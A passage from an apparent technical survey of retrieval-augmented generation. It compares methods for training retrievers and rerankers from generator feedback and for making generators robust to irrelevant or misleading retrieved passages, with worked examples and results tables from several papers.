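Here a_j is the retriever's probability for the row, g_j is a random number, and τ is a constant called the temperature. If three rows have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the random numbers are left out, the shares equal the probabilities at τ = 1. At τ = 0.5 they are about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and at τ = 0.1 the first row's share is almost 1. A low temperature therefore comes close to picking one row, but the shares still change smoothly with the probabilities, so the generator's error can be used to train the retriever.

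The random numbers are drawn so that each row ranks first with its own probability, so a row with probability 0.2 ranks first about one time in five. Training therefore also includes rows that the retriever does not currently prefer, and if one of them leads to a better reply, its score rises. Qin and colleagues found this training more stable when they first trained the retriever on the guessed labels.

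| System | Consistency, navigation | Entity F1, in-car | Entity F1, CamRest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem2Seq | 38.1% | 33.4 | 42.4 |
| DSR | 70.3% | 51.9 | 53.6 |
| Row choice, guessed labels | 65.8% | 51.9 | 58.0 |
| Row choice, Gumbel-Softmax | 72.1% | 53.7 | 58.6 |

End-to-end training improved all three scores. The comparison with the older systems gives weaker support for choosing a row explicitly. DSR has no row selector and instead spreads attention over the table, guided by a learned summary of the dialogue. It was still more consistent than the row selector trained on guessed labels and equal to it on in-car Entity F1. The Gumbel-Softmax version beat DSR by only 1.8 points in consistency. On CamRest, explicit row choice led by four to five points in Entity F1.

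Some replies also need more than one row. Such cases were rare in Qin and colleagues' data but are easy to find in MultiWOZ. In a dialogue that Chen and colleagues reproduce, the user wants an expensive Chinese restaurant in the centre of Cambridge. The reference reply names four (the Ugly Duckling, Tang Chinese, HK Fusion, and Sesame Restaurant and Bar), so a system that keeps only one row cannot write it.

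### Adding up over several entries

Lewis and colleagues' original RAG weights the generator's results by the retrieval probabilities, and the same sum can train the retriever without choosing an entry at all. For a question x, a correct reply y and retrieved entries e_1 to e_K, the probability of the reply is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} q(e_i \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, e_i)$$

The first factor is the retriever's probability for the entry, and the second is the generator's probability of writing the correct reply from that entry alone. The sum, called the marginal likelihood, changes smoothly with the retriever's scores, so training can raise it directly.

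Suppose the retriever gives three entries probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the generator's likelihoods for the correct reply are 0.02, 0.2 and 0.01:

| Entry | Retrieval probability | Likelihood of the reply | Product | Revised weight | Push on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.14 | −0.36 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.060 | 0.83 | +0.53 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.03 | −0.17 |

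The products add up to 0.072. Dividing each product by this total gives the revised weights, which show how much each entry contributed to the correct reply. The gradient for each entry's score is its revised weight minus its retrieval probability, so training raises the second entry's score and lowers the other two. After one step of size 1, the retrieval probabilities are about 0.34, 0.50 and 0.16, and the total rises to 0.108.

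The calculation has two weaknesses. Entries outside the top K get no training signal, so if the retriever misses the gold entry, training can only reorder the wrong ones. The signal is also weak when the retriever gives the best entry a very low probability. For example, if the retriever's probabilities were 0.6, 0.001 and 0.399, the second entry would get a revised weight of only about 0.012, even though it best supports the reply.

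Shen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Retrieval-Generation Alignment for End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialogue System*, used the marginal likelihood to train the retriever of MK-TOD. They first trained it on string-matched labels, then jointly with the generator. Compared with freezing the retriever after the first stage, joint training raised entity F1 on the pooled MultiWOZ entries by 0.79, 0.28 and 0.81 points in three versions of the system, which differ in how the generator learns about the retrieval ranking.

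Gains this small would mean little in one system, but all three systems improved. The retriever also had little room to improve on this measure, since it already placed 91.39% of the gold entries in its top seven. That share rose to between 92.5% and 92.7% with joint training. Joint training takes more computation, because the generator has to compute the likelihood of the reply separately for every retrieved entry.

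### Matching the retriever to a fixed generator

In joint training, the generator's likelihoods shift as it learns, so the retriever's training target keeps changing. One alternative is to freeze the generator. Chen and colleagues describe REPLUG (2023) as treating a frozen language model as a black box and training only the retriever. RA-DIT (2023) also trains the two parts separately. *FedRAG* (Fajardo, Emerson and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a software library for this kind of training, explains the retriever step. The retriever's scores for the retrieved passages form one probability distribution, and the generator's likelihoods of the right answer form another. Training reduces the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, which measures how far apart they are.

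In the example above, dividing the likelihoods by their sum gives targets of 0.09, 0.87 and 0.04. Unlike the revised weights, these targets do not depend on the retriever's current scores. The method needs no gradients from the generator, so it is practical with models too large to retrain. But it requires the probability the generator assigns to a given answer, which some commercial models do not provide.

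DF-TOD, the dialogue system that lost less than a point when its entries were pooled, uses a similar target while its generator is still learning. *Dual-Feedback Knowledge Retrieval for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced it, shows how the generator's feedback can mislead the retriever. A user asks for a moderately priced Chinese restaurant in the east of the city. The right entry is Chesterton, but the generator scores the entry Milton as the most relevant, so training would push the retriever towards Milton.

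Part of the reason is that most words in a reply do not depend on the entry. "May be what you're looking for" is about as likely after one restaurant as after another. DF-TOD's scoring formula shrinks the differences further by dividing the logarithm of each likelihood by the length of the reply. For a 20-token reply, the example's likelihoods become targets of about 0.32, 0.36 and 0.31. The second entry still ranks first, but a small error in the generator could change the order.

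Shi and colleagues therefore added negative feedback. The generator writes several candidate replies, and the system picks one that the generator rates as likely but that overlaps poorly with the reference reply. It then scores the entries by how well they support this bad reply. Training keeps the retriever's scores closer to those for the right reply than to those for the bad one. They compared the methods on the pooled MultiWOZ entries with the same T5-Base architecture:

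| Signal for training the retriever | Needed values found in the top 7 | Entity F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None, retriever fixed after string matching | 83.46% | 48.07 |
| Marginal likelihood | 84.15% | 49.26 |
| Generator's attention to each entry | 85.71% | 49.44 |
| Likelihood of the right reply | 87.97% | 50.32 |
| The same, with negative feedback | 90.98% | 51.61 |

The marginal likelihood again added about a point, and the full method added 3.5. Negative feedback also raised the attention-based method's Entity F1 from 49.44 to 50.23. The generator's mistakes therefore seem to limit several of these methods.

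The approach also worked with ChatGPT as a frozen generator. The interface did not return reply probabilities, so Shi and colleagues adapted the scoring. With a few examples in the prompt, Entity F1 rose from 28.73 to 31.46, far below the 51.61 of the much smaller T5-Base, which was trained on the dialogues. Training on ChatGPT's feedback is also expensive, because ChatGPT has to process every example again in each pass through the data.

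### Training against hard distractors

All these dialogue systems start from string-matched labels, which cause problems when entries are similar. In the restaurant dialogue, the four expensive restaurants in the centre match the reply equally well. A rule that accepts only one positive example therefore leaves out three rows that the reply also needs. In other dialogues, the entry with the most matches may be the wrong one.

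Chen and colleagues designed ReAL to deal with this in two stages. In the first, contrastive training raises the retriever's score for a matching dialogue and entry relative to the other entries in the training batch. ReAL uses the top K entries as matches, rather than only the one with the most string matches as in ordinary contrastive training, and weights each by its share of the retriever's current scores. With scores of 8, 6, 4 and 2, the weights would be 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so a doubtful entry counts for less.

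These weights come from the retriever itself, so they could reinforce its mistakes. ReAL adds a check from a frozen generator, which computes the likelihood of the reference reply given each of the retriever's top K entries. Training brings the retrieval probabilities closer to these likelihoods. The comparison covers only these entries, so it concentrates on hard distractors such as Warkworth House.

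The second stage unfreezes the generator. The generator writes a reply from each entry alone, the system scores each reply by its word overlap with the reference, and the retriever learns to rank the entries in line with those scores. Generating K complete replies per turn takes more computation than calculating likelihoods.

Chen and colleagues removed the parts one at a time, averaging each result over five runs. The table gives Entity F1 on MultiWOZ with T5-Base:

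| Version | Seven entries | Pooled entries |
|---|---|---|
| Full ReAL | 55.13 | 54.43 |
| Without weighted positives | 54.04 | 52.89 |
| Without the frozen generator's feedback | 54.34 | 53.23 |
| Without either | 53.17 | 51.38 |
| Without the second stage | 54.10 | 53.29 |

When the weighted positives are removed, ordinary contrastive training replaces them. Each part improves the score by about one point with seven entries and slightly more with pooled entries. Removing both parts of the first stage lowers the score by 1.96 points with seven entries and 3.05 with pooled entries. The larger drop with pooled entries is consistent with the first stage mainly teaching the retriever to reject distractors, since the pooled base has many more of them. Better pre-training, before the generator is trained, accounts for more of the gain than the later joint training.

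### A guide that has the answer

In open conversation, the likelihood signal also gives low scores to some relevant passages, because several replies could be good but the training data contain only one. If someone mentions pasta, a good reply could be about bucatini or about a Sicilian dish with sardines. If the recorded reply is about bucatini, a passage about the sardine dish gets a low score.

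Paranjape, Khattab and colleagues (2021), in *Hindsight*, added a second retriever for training only. This guide receives the conversation and the recorded reply, so it can search the whole collection for the passage behind the reply. With the guide's distribution written as Q and the ordinary retriever's as P, training raises a lower bound on the marginal likelihood:

$$\log p(y \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\big[\log p(y \mid x, z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q \,\|\, P\big)$$

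The first term trains the generator on passages chosen by the guide. The second brings the guide and the ordinary retriever closer together. The bound is exact when Q equals the revised weights, which were 0.14, 0.83 and 0.03 in the example. The guide learns to estimate those weights and can also find passages that the ordinary retriever missed.

On Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of conversations in which one speaker draws on Wikipedia, the method helped most further down the ranking. The ordinary retriever trained with this method ranked the passage behind the recorded reply first in 41.1% of cases, compared with 38.9% for marginal-likelihood training. It placed the passage in the top ten in 63.9% of cases, compared with 52.8%. With marginal-likelihood training, even the top 100 contained the passage in only 55.8% of cases. The abstract reports a 23% improvement for the top ten, but these figures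 give a relative improvement of 21%. On web questions with one expected answer, the top-ten gain was only 1.2 points, since the question alone already points to the right passage.

The generator's replies also shared more unusual words with the passages it received. A generator that relies more on its input will also rely more on a distractor, so the quality of retrieval becomes more important. Paranjape and colleagues say that in question answering the generator should not use a passage that lacks the answer, whereas conversation benefits from varied passages. Their method can adjust how much the generator relies on its passages by mixing the guide's passages with those of the ordinary retriever. The mixing is also necessary because no guide is available once the system is in use.

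Estimates of the bound's gradient can be biased or very noisy. *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the guide but filters the passages it proposes. The method scores each proposed passage by multiplying its retrieval probability by the answer likelihood and dividing by the guide's own probability, then compares that score with the last accepted passage's score. In the example, if the guide rates the first two entries equally, the second scores six times as high as the first (0.060 against 0.010 before the division). The method always accepts a move from the first to the second, but accepts a move back only one time in six. After 50 such steps, the accepted passages serve as labels for ordinary supervised training.

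| Training method | Right passage ranked first, index fixed | Right passage ranked first, index rebuilt | Exact match on Google questions, index fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal likelihood | 38.97% | 47.77% | 50.52% |
| Guide, as in Hindsight | 38.91% | 48.54% | 49.03% |
| Guide with filtering | 40.35% | 49.44% | 51.05% |

The two middle columns come from OR-QuAC, a set of conversational questions with 68,000 passages. Filtering gave the best result in each column, but the differences between methods are small. Before any joint training, the retriever ranked the right passage first in 31.16% of OR-QuAC cases. Marginal-likelihood training added 7.8 points, and the filtered guide added only 1.4 more. Cao and colleagues note that earlier work on Atlas found no systematic difference between several training objectives.

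### Keeping the index up to date

Rebuilding the index made a larger difference on OR-QuAC than the choice of method. The index stores passage vectors computed in advance, so they go out of date if training changes the part of the retriever that computes them. Lewis and colleagues avoided this by freezing that part and training only the part that handles the question.

Cao and colleagues trained both parts and rebuilt the index every 100 steps. With each of the three methods, the share of cases in which the right passage ranked first rose by about nine percentage points. Rebuilding the index for 68,000 passages took just under two minutes, while the 100 training steps took about three. Rebuilding can therefore add more than half to the training time, though they say it hardly affects it.

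Rebuilding the index for Wikipedia's 24 million passages took six hours on four data-centre graphics processors. Rebuilding it every 100 steps in a run of 20,000 steps would take 200 rebuilds, or 50 days. When the index was rebuilt only every 2,000 to 5,000 steps, the improvement was marginal. To reduce the computation, Paranjape and colleagues rebuild the index at the start of each training round, store the top 100 passages for every question, and train on those passages until the next round. Two rounds were often enough.

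Recomputing the vectors takes only moments for a small knowledge base such as a table of hotels. The pooled MultiWOZ base that Shen and colleagues used has 223 entries.

### Rewarding a reranker for good answers

Another way to avoid the index is to leave the first search unchanged and train only the reranker, the slower model that re-sorts the top candidates. *Optimizing RAG Rerankers with LLM Feedback via Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this with rewards instead of labels. A keyword search supplies 100 passages, and the reranker picks a few at random, one at a time, with probability proportional to its scores. After each pick, a frozen 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, answers the question from the passages picked so far.

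The reward is the sum of exact match, token F1, and a term that is 1 if the reply contains the right answer and −1 if it doesn't. A perfect answer gets 3, and one that shares no tokens with the right answer gets −1. The method compares this reward with the reward for the original reranker's top picks and raises the probability of picks that did better. Limits on the size of each update keep the reranker close to its starting point.

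This signal can measure the harm a passage does alongside another, because a second passage that turns a correct answer into a wrong one lowers the reward. Most of the other methods leave this out. The marginal likelihood, the frozen-generator target and ReAL's second stage all test each entry alone, so they can show that the Warkworth House entry does not support the right reply, but not that it misleads the generator when the right entry is also present. The reranker trained on this signal still scores each passage separately, so it cannot take account of the passages already picked.

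| System | Token F1, HotpotQA | Token F1, AmbigNQ |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search only | 35.42 | 32.18 |
| With the original reranker | 41.23 | 48.55 |
| With the reranker after reward training | 43.22 | 49.67 |

Reward training added 1.99 points on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several passages, and 1.12 points on AmbigNQ, whose questions are reworded to have one clear answer. Wu and colleagues found both gains statistically significant. The ready-made reranker had already added about 6 points on HotpotQA and 16 on AmbigNQ, so a developer without a reranker should add one first.

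The method used four consumer graphics cards for the reranker and two professional ones for the frozen generator. Each training question needs several generated answers, but storing and reusing them cut the number of generator calls by nearly half late in training. Reranking cannot restore a passage that the first search missed. The gain with one passage was only 0.02 points on MuSiQue, a harder set of multi-step questions for which the keyword search finds few of the needed passages.

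### Learning the quirks of one generator

A retriever trained on one generator's results might learn to pick entries that suit that generator instead of relevant ones. If the generator can answer a question without retrieval, it may assign the answer the same likelihood whichever entry it receives. When that happens, the revised weights equal the retrieval probabilities, and the retriever learns nothing from that question. An irrelevant entry can also receive a higher weight by accident, for example when the recorded reply is just "5 miles" and three rows of the in-car table share that value.

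If quirks mattered much, a reranker should work best with the generator that trained it. Wu and colleagues trained one reranker on feedback from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and another on feedback from the 7-billion version, then tried both with three generators. The figures are token F1 on HotpotQA:

| Generator that answers | Original reranker | Trained with the 3B model | Trained with the 7B model |
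|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.69 | 31.56 | 31.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.23 | 42.65 | 43.22 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 44.62 | 45.99 | 46.37 |

The baseline for the 7B model comes from the main results because the appendix lists it as 31.94, probably a copying error. The reranker trained with the 7B model did better in every row, even when the 3B model wrote the answers. The quality of the feedback seems to matter more than using the same model for training and answering. These generators are closely related, but Wu and colleagues also report gains with Llama 3.1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two differently worded prompts gave gains of 1.8 and 1.95 points, similar to the gain with the original prompt.

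Chen and colleagues found similar transfer in dialogue. They put ReAL's pre-trained retriever into DF-TOD and MAKER without adapting it to either, and Entity F1 rose by 1.05 to 1.84 points on MultiWOZ and CamRest. All the generators in that test were versions of T5, so it is weaker evidence of transfer than Wu and colleagues' results.

A retriever trained this way still retrieves some distractors. Shen and colleagues' retriever ranked the gold entry first about 81% of the time on MultiWOZ, so the trade-off between missing relevant entries and including distractors remains.

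## Training the generator to ignore distractors

Since no retriever keeps every distractor out, many researchers train the generator to ignore them. If a generator reliably copies the address from the Valero row, the hospital row next to it does no harm.

Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* that retrieved text should improve a model's answers when it is relevant and should not make them worse when it is irrelevant. They expected models to fall short of this goal because a language model's ordinary training includes no retrieved passages.

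Shen, Blloshmi and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing “Implicit” Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, wrote the goal as a formula for a question q, retrieved text c and right answer a*:

$$p_{\text{robust}}(a \mid q, c) = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ for } a = a^*, \; 0 \text{ otherwise} & \text{if } c \text{ contains } a^* \\ p(a \mid q) & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

In the second case, the model answers as if it had received no text. That works for questions about famous people, whom the model may have learned about in training. It works less well for the in-car assistant, since a model is unlikely to have memorised a gas station's address and would do better to reply that it can't find one.

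### One irrelevant passage

Yoran and colleagues first measured how far an ordinary model was from this goal by giving Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, questions from five datasets. Natural Questions contains single-fact questions that people typed into Google, while questions in 2WikiMQA and Bamboogle require several facts. StrategyQA asks questions such as whether Arnold Schwarzenegger could deadlift a black rhinoceros, and Fermi asks for estimates, such as how many high fives LeBron James has given.

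The model received no passage, the top Google result from Wikipedia, or a random passage, which was the top result for some other question. The scores run from 0 to 100:

| Question set | No passage | Top result | Random passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.6 | 40.6 | 22.0 |
| 2WikiMQA | 32.0 | 53.1 | 17.5 |
| Bamboogle | 47.4 | 62.7 | 26.3 |
| StrategyQA | 65.6 | 59.6 | 52.7 |
| Fermi | 27.7 | 25.6 | 13.8 |

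The top retrieved result raised scores on the first three datasets and lowered them on the last two, though the drop on Fermi could be due to chance. A random passage lowered scores on all five datasets, by 8 to 21 points.

The prompt caused part of this damage. In the test above, each of its few worked examples included retrieved passages. When Yoran and colleagues used examples without passages, a random passage lowered scores by only 1 to 8 points. An example that pairs a passage with an answer seems to make the model more likely to use whatever passage comes next.

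They also looked at questions that the model answered correctly without a passage but incorrectly with one. On Natural Questions, the wrong answer appeared in the passage 77% of the time when the passage was a low-ranked search result. With random passages the share was 37%, so most of those errors were not simple copying. Random passages also disrupted the model's planning. On 37% of the 2WikiMQA questions, it never reached a final answer, usually because it went into a loop.

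### Fine-tuning on good and bad passages

Yoran and colleagues then fine-tuned the model, training it further on a small, specialised set of examples. They used 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and about 400 to 500 from each of two sets of multi-step questions. They paired each question, or each step of a multi-step question, with the top search result, a low-ranked result or a random passage, with equal probability. The target answer was the same whichever passage they used. Training took at most three and a half hours on one graphics processor.

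For comparison, they trained one version without passages and another with top results only. The table shows the scores when the test passage was random:

| Question set | No passages in training or test | Trained without passages | Trained on top results | Trained on the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 34.1 | 31.1 | 31.4 | 33.8 |
| 2WikiMQA | 42.2 | 40.4 | 37.5 | 41.6 |
| StrategyQA | 69.8 | 66.6 | 66.9 | 69.9 |

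After training on the mix, the model did about as well with a random passage as a fine-tuned model did with no passage. This training also did not hurt performance when the passage was good. With the top search result, the model scored 45.7, 66.9 and 70.1 on the three sets, close to the version trained only on top results.

Most of the improvement came from training on the task itself. The version trained without passages lost only 2 to 3 points when given a random passage, whereas the prompted model had lost 8 to 15 on these sets. Including bad passages in the training mix added another 1 to 3 points.

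The fine-tuned 13B model outperformed a larger model that was only prompted. It scored 45.7 on Natural Questions when given the top search result, while Llama 2 70B scored at most 42.4.

On single-fact questions, the model received one passage at a time, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to ignore a useless passage, but not that it can pick the Valero row out of five.

### Training on gold passages only

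Developers often fine-tune a generator on gold passages alone to teach it to extract answers from text. Shen, Blloshmi and colleagues show that this can backfire. They trained five open models on about 3,000 examples from each of five question sets, with distractors in none, 20% or 50% of the examples. They used hard distractors from the retriever's top ten results.

The score is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer. The results for Vicuna-33B, the largest of the five, were:

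| Question set | No passage, trained without | Distractor, not fine-tuned | Distractor, trained on gold only | Distractor, trained on half distractors | Gold passage, trained on gold only | Gold passage, trained on half distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA (general facts) | 53.9 | 53.3 | 20.2 | 53.1 | 75.1 | 74.6 |
| ePQA (products) | 53.5 | 45.6 | 44.4 | 53.3 | 81.0 | 82.5 |
| SciQ (science) | 64.3 | 54.1 | 38.0 | 61.9 | 82.0 | 80.3 |
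| MuSiQue (multi-step) | 22.8 | 12.8 | 4.6 | 15.3 | 55.7 | 51.4 |
| TopiOCQA (conversation) | 48.6 | 29.0 | 24.8 | 44.6 | 71.4 | 68.1 |

On AmbigQA, training on gold passages cut the score with a distractor from 53.3 to 20.2, apparently because the model had learned to rely on any passage. When half of the training examples included distractors, the score returned to 53.1, which matches the score without retrieval but is no better than before fine-tuning. The four smaller models did improve, by 2 to 14 points. On the multi-step questions, Vicuna-33B still scored well below its result without passages.

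Training a model to ignore distractors may also make it ignore useful passages, but any such effect is small and inconsistent. In the last two columns, scores fall by 3 to 4 points on the two hardest sets, though each test had only 200 questions. With gold passages on MuSiQue, all three Vicuna models lost a little, while both Llama 2 models gained 5 points or more.

### Gold passages among distractors

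In a working system, the gold document usually arrives with distractors. In *RAFT*, Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on such inputs. Each example had a question, one gold document and four distractors, and the target answer included reasoning that quoted the relevant text word for word. To answer a question about the home city of the Oberoi family's hotel company, for example, the model had to quote one sentence linking the family to the Oberoi Group and another placing the group's head office in Delhi.

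| Model | PubMed | HotpotQA | Hugging Face | Torch Hub | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without documents, none at test | 59.7 | 6.4 | 61.1 | 84.9 | 86.6 |
| Fine-tuned without documents, retrieval at test | 71.6 | 4.4 | 42.6 | 82.8 | 60.3 |
| RAFT without written reasoning | 68.3 | 25.6 | 59.1 | 86.6 | 83.2 |
| RAFT | 73.3 | 35.3 | 74.0 | 85.0 | 86.9 |
| GPT-3.5, not fine-tuned, with retrieval | 71.6 | 41.5 | 29.1 | 60.2 | 65.6 |

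The answers in the last three sets are calls to software libraries. On four of the five sets, retrieval lowered the score of the model trained without documents, by 26 points on TensorFlow Hub. RAFT removed that damage, but on Torch Hub and TensorFlow Hub it only matched the model that used no documents at all.

Written reasoning accounts for much of RAFT's lead elsewhere, since leaving it out lowered scores by 10 points on HotpotQA and 15 on Hugging Face. Zhang, Patil and colleagues tested the effect of distractors separately by varying their number during training. Training on the gold document alone often gave worse results than training with distractors. The best number of distractors was three for Natural Questions and one for HotpotQA.

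RAFT also leaves the gold document out of some training examples but keeps the same target answer, which forces the model to memorise the answer. The best share of examples to keep the gold document in ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the question set. Memorising makes sense here because Zhang, Patil and colleagues test the model on the same collection of documents it trained on. Memorising the in-car table would be a bad idea, because addresses change.

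Models can also learn to decline when the evidence is missing. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *CORD*, trained Phi-3 3B, a small model from Microsoft, on passages in both the retriever's order and a shuffled order, and penalised it when the order changed its answer. On questions whose evidence was missing from the input, its accuracy rose from 54.8% to 98.8%. Simpler training on reordered passages raised it to 95.8%. The model's score on answerable questions also rose slightly, from 56.5 to 58.7, which shows that it had not learned to refuse everything.

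### Telling similar rows apart

The problem is harder for dialogue systems, because retrieved rows such as those for A and B Guesthouse and Warkworth House are nearly alike. Shen and colleagues, who built MK-TOD, suspect that ordinary training gives the generator little practice in telling such rows apart, since most words in a reply do not depend on the row.

They therefore attached three labels to each retrieved row: its rank, the retriever's confidence (low, medium or high), and whether the dialogue had already mentioned it. In the guesthouse conversation, the third label would single out A and B Guesthouse, because the user had asked for it by name. The labels can be special tokens or sentences such as "This is the top-1 recalled entity with low confidence".

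A third version uses no labels and changes the training instead. For each of the top-ranked rows, it compares the probability of the correct reply with and without that row. If d is the logarithm of that probability divided by the reply's length, the penalty for row i is

$$\max(0,\; d_{\text{no row}} - d_i + \lambda)$$

If d is −0.9 without the row and −0.8 with it, and the margin λ is 0.3, the penalty is 0.2. The penalty reaches zero once the row raises d by at least 0.3. This rewards the generator for using the top rows, but it does not directly compare Warkworth House with the right guesthouse.

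During training, Shen and colleagues also added a negative entry, the row with the lowest retrieval score in the whole knowledge base. They left it out at test time. The table gives Entity F1 on the pooled MultiWOZ entries:

| Version | Without negative entry | With negative entry |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Base, labels as tokens | 49.46 | 50.35 |
| T5-Base, labels as sentences | 49.85 | 50.69 |
| T5-Base, margin penalty | 48.32 | 51.35 |
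| ChatGPT, labels as tokens | 30.69 | 30.47 |
| ChatGPT, labels as sentences | 32.04 | 31.88 |

All three trained versions improved, but two gained less than a point, which is smaller than the variation between published scores for the same system. The third gained three points, which is more convincing. Its retriever's Recall@7 rose by less than half a point, so most of the benefit probably came from the generator. It is a little surprising that such an easy distractor helped at all, and using a similar hotel as the distractor might have helped more.

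The generator with rank labels used top-ranked rows more often than the one without, which helps only when the ranking is right. In roughly one case in five, the retriever ranks the wrong entry first, so the top-rank label goes to a distractor.

### Training search agents on invented distractors

Newer systems often let the model run several searches and decide what to look up next. One misleading result can then affect every later step. Tao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RAGShaper*, trained such agents on distractors that a language model had written for the purpose:

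- **Doppelgänger:** a close match with the wrong date or version, such as the 2025 financial report when the question is about 2024.
- **False shortcut:** a passage that claims a direct link between two facts and skips the step that really connects them.
- **Fragmented puzzle:** passages that each hold only part of the answer, such as one year's profits when the question covers several years.
- **Subjective fallacy:** an opinion that contradicts the facts.

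A large open model, gpt-oss-120b, then acted as the teacher and solved the tasks. The results of its first search always included two invented distractors. Each later search had a 50% chance of returning them, unless the previous search had done so. Tao and colleagues kept only the runs that ended in a nearly perfect answer. They used 4,500 of these to fine-tune Qwen3-30B, so the smaller model learned from examples in which the teacher answered well despite distractors.

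| Training data for Qwen3-30B | Average exact match | Average token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented tasks without distractors | 33.8 | 51.6 |
| Questions written by people | 42.3 | 58.0 |
| Invented tasks with distractors | 48.8 | 59.8 |

Averaged over four ordinary question sets, training with distractors raised exact match by 15 points but token F1 by only 8, so part of the gain probably comes from answers worded more like the reference. The version trained without distractors is also a weak baseline, since it did worse than the version trained on questions written by people. Compared with that stronger version, training with distractors gained 6.5 points in exact match and under 2 in token F1. The test sets contain no invented distractors, so the results show better question answering in general but don't measure resistance to the four types of distractor.

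Developers can also put distractors into a model's general training. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes a method that inserts up to three competing instructions and up to three irrelevant pieces of data into a training example without changing the target answer.

### New questions and new distractors

Most of these gains come from tests that resemble the training data. Yoran and colleagues tried a harder case by training on StrategyQA and 2WikiMQA and testing on Bamboogle and Fermi. On Bamboogle with random passages, the model trained on mixed passages scored 43.6, against 29.8 for the one trained without passages. On Fermi, the scores were too close to tell apart. However, the original model scored 47.4 on Bamboogle without fine-tuning or a passage, so the training may have weakened its ability to answer new questions.

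Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, report much worse results. They trained three reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, on a general set of instructions with random documents, unrelated chats and hard distractors. They then tested the models with distractors from other sources on 11 benchmarks covering retrieval, reasoning, tool use and alignment.

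Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average score in eight of nine comparisons. Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and receives rewards, did better. One version rewarded only the final answer, while the other also rewarded the model for first writing down the useful information from its input, as judged by a second model.

| Model and distractor | No training | Fine-tuning | Reward for the answer | Reward for answer and evidence |
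|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, random documents | 35.7 | 21.2 | 38.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, hard distractors | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, random documents | 45.5 | 32.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, hard distractors | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

The scores are harmonic means, a kind of average that low values pull down sharply. Lee, Jo and colleagues report 55.5 for the last entry in the first row, but the harmonic mean of the 11 scores behind it is 44.6.

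They attribute the losses to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases older abilities. This is plausible, since fine-tuning also lowered scores on contest mathematics. But the comparison covers only inputs with distractors, so it can't show whether the model became easier to distract or worse at everything. Yoran and colleagues may have got different results simply because they fine-tuned and tested on the same kinds of question.

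The rewards helped less on the three retrieval benchmarks than on average. With hard distractors, rewarding both answer and evidence raised the two Qwen models' scores by 3 to 5 points. A closely related version of Qwen3-4B had lost 21 to 54 points to hard distractors on those benchmarks, so most of the damage remained.

Training on random passages may also prepare the generator poorly for harder distractors. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that models asked to judge documents before answering can easily distinguish real evidence from passages taken from other questions, but have more difficulty with generated passages that assert a plausible wrong answer.

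### Updated facts and closed models

A robust generator should ignore a useless retrieved row but accept a new one that contradicts its memory. None of these studies tests the second ability separately. Yoran and colleagues removed single-fact training questions that a larger model could not answer from memory, to avoid training their model to make things up. This precaution is reasonable, but it also meant that relying on memory usually worked in training, so a model trained this way might ignore an updated row.

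Many developers can't use these methods because they can reach the model only through a company's API. Strong closed models are still vulnerable to distractors. Shen, Blloshmi and colleagues found that a 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 71.1 on AmbigQA with no passage and 52.5 with a distractor, a larger drop than for any open model they tested. Lee, Jo and colleagues found that hard distractors cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on MuSiQue from 87.3 to 37.4, although its score on SealQA, another retrieval benchmark, barely changed.

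Prompting helps only modestly. Shen and colleagues' sentence labels raised ChatGPT's Entity F1 from 30.31 to 32.04 on the pooled entries, and from 32.87 to 35.84 when each dialogue had its own small table. Lee, Jo and colleagues tried a prompt designed for finding evidence in long inputs, which changed the two Qwen models' average scores by between −6% and +2%.

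## Filtering entries before the answer is written

A developer can also put a separate check between the retriever and the generator without changing either. If the check removes the hospital row, the generator can't give the hospital's address. The checking model is usually much smaller than the generator, so it takes less computation than retraining either part, and it works with closed models. But the check can also remove the Valero row by mistake, and then even a perfect generator has nothing to copy from.

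### Checking the answer against the passages

The bluntest filter keeps or discards all the retrieved text together. Yoran and colleagues tried one in 2023, alongside their fine-tuning. The generator answers each question twice, once with the retrieved text and once without it. A second model, with 407 million parameters, then estimates the probability that the retrieved text supports the first answer. If the probability is at least 0.5, the system uses that answer. Otherwise it uses the answer written without the retrieved text. Judging support in this way is called entailment, and ready-made models for it exist, so Yoran and colleagues didn't have to train one for the filter.

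One question was who plays Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital*. The search returned a text about the actor Jason Gerhardt, known for playing Cooper Barrett. Llama 2 13B answered correctly without this text and wrongly with it. Since the text contains nothing about who plays Jason, the check should reject the wrong answer.

The table gives scores from 0 to 100 with the same prompt as in the earlier test of random passages:

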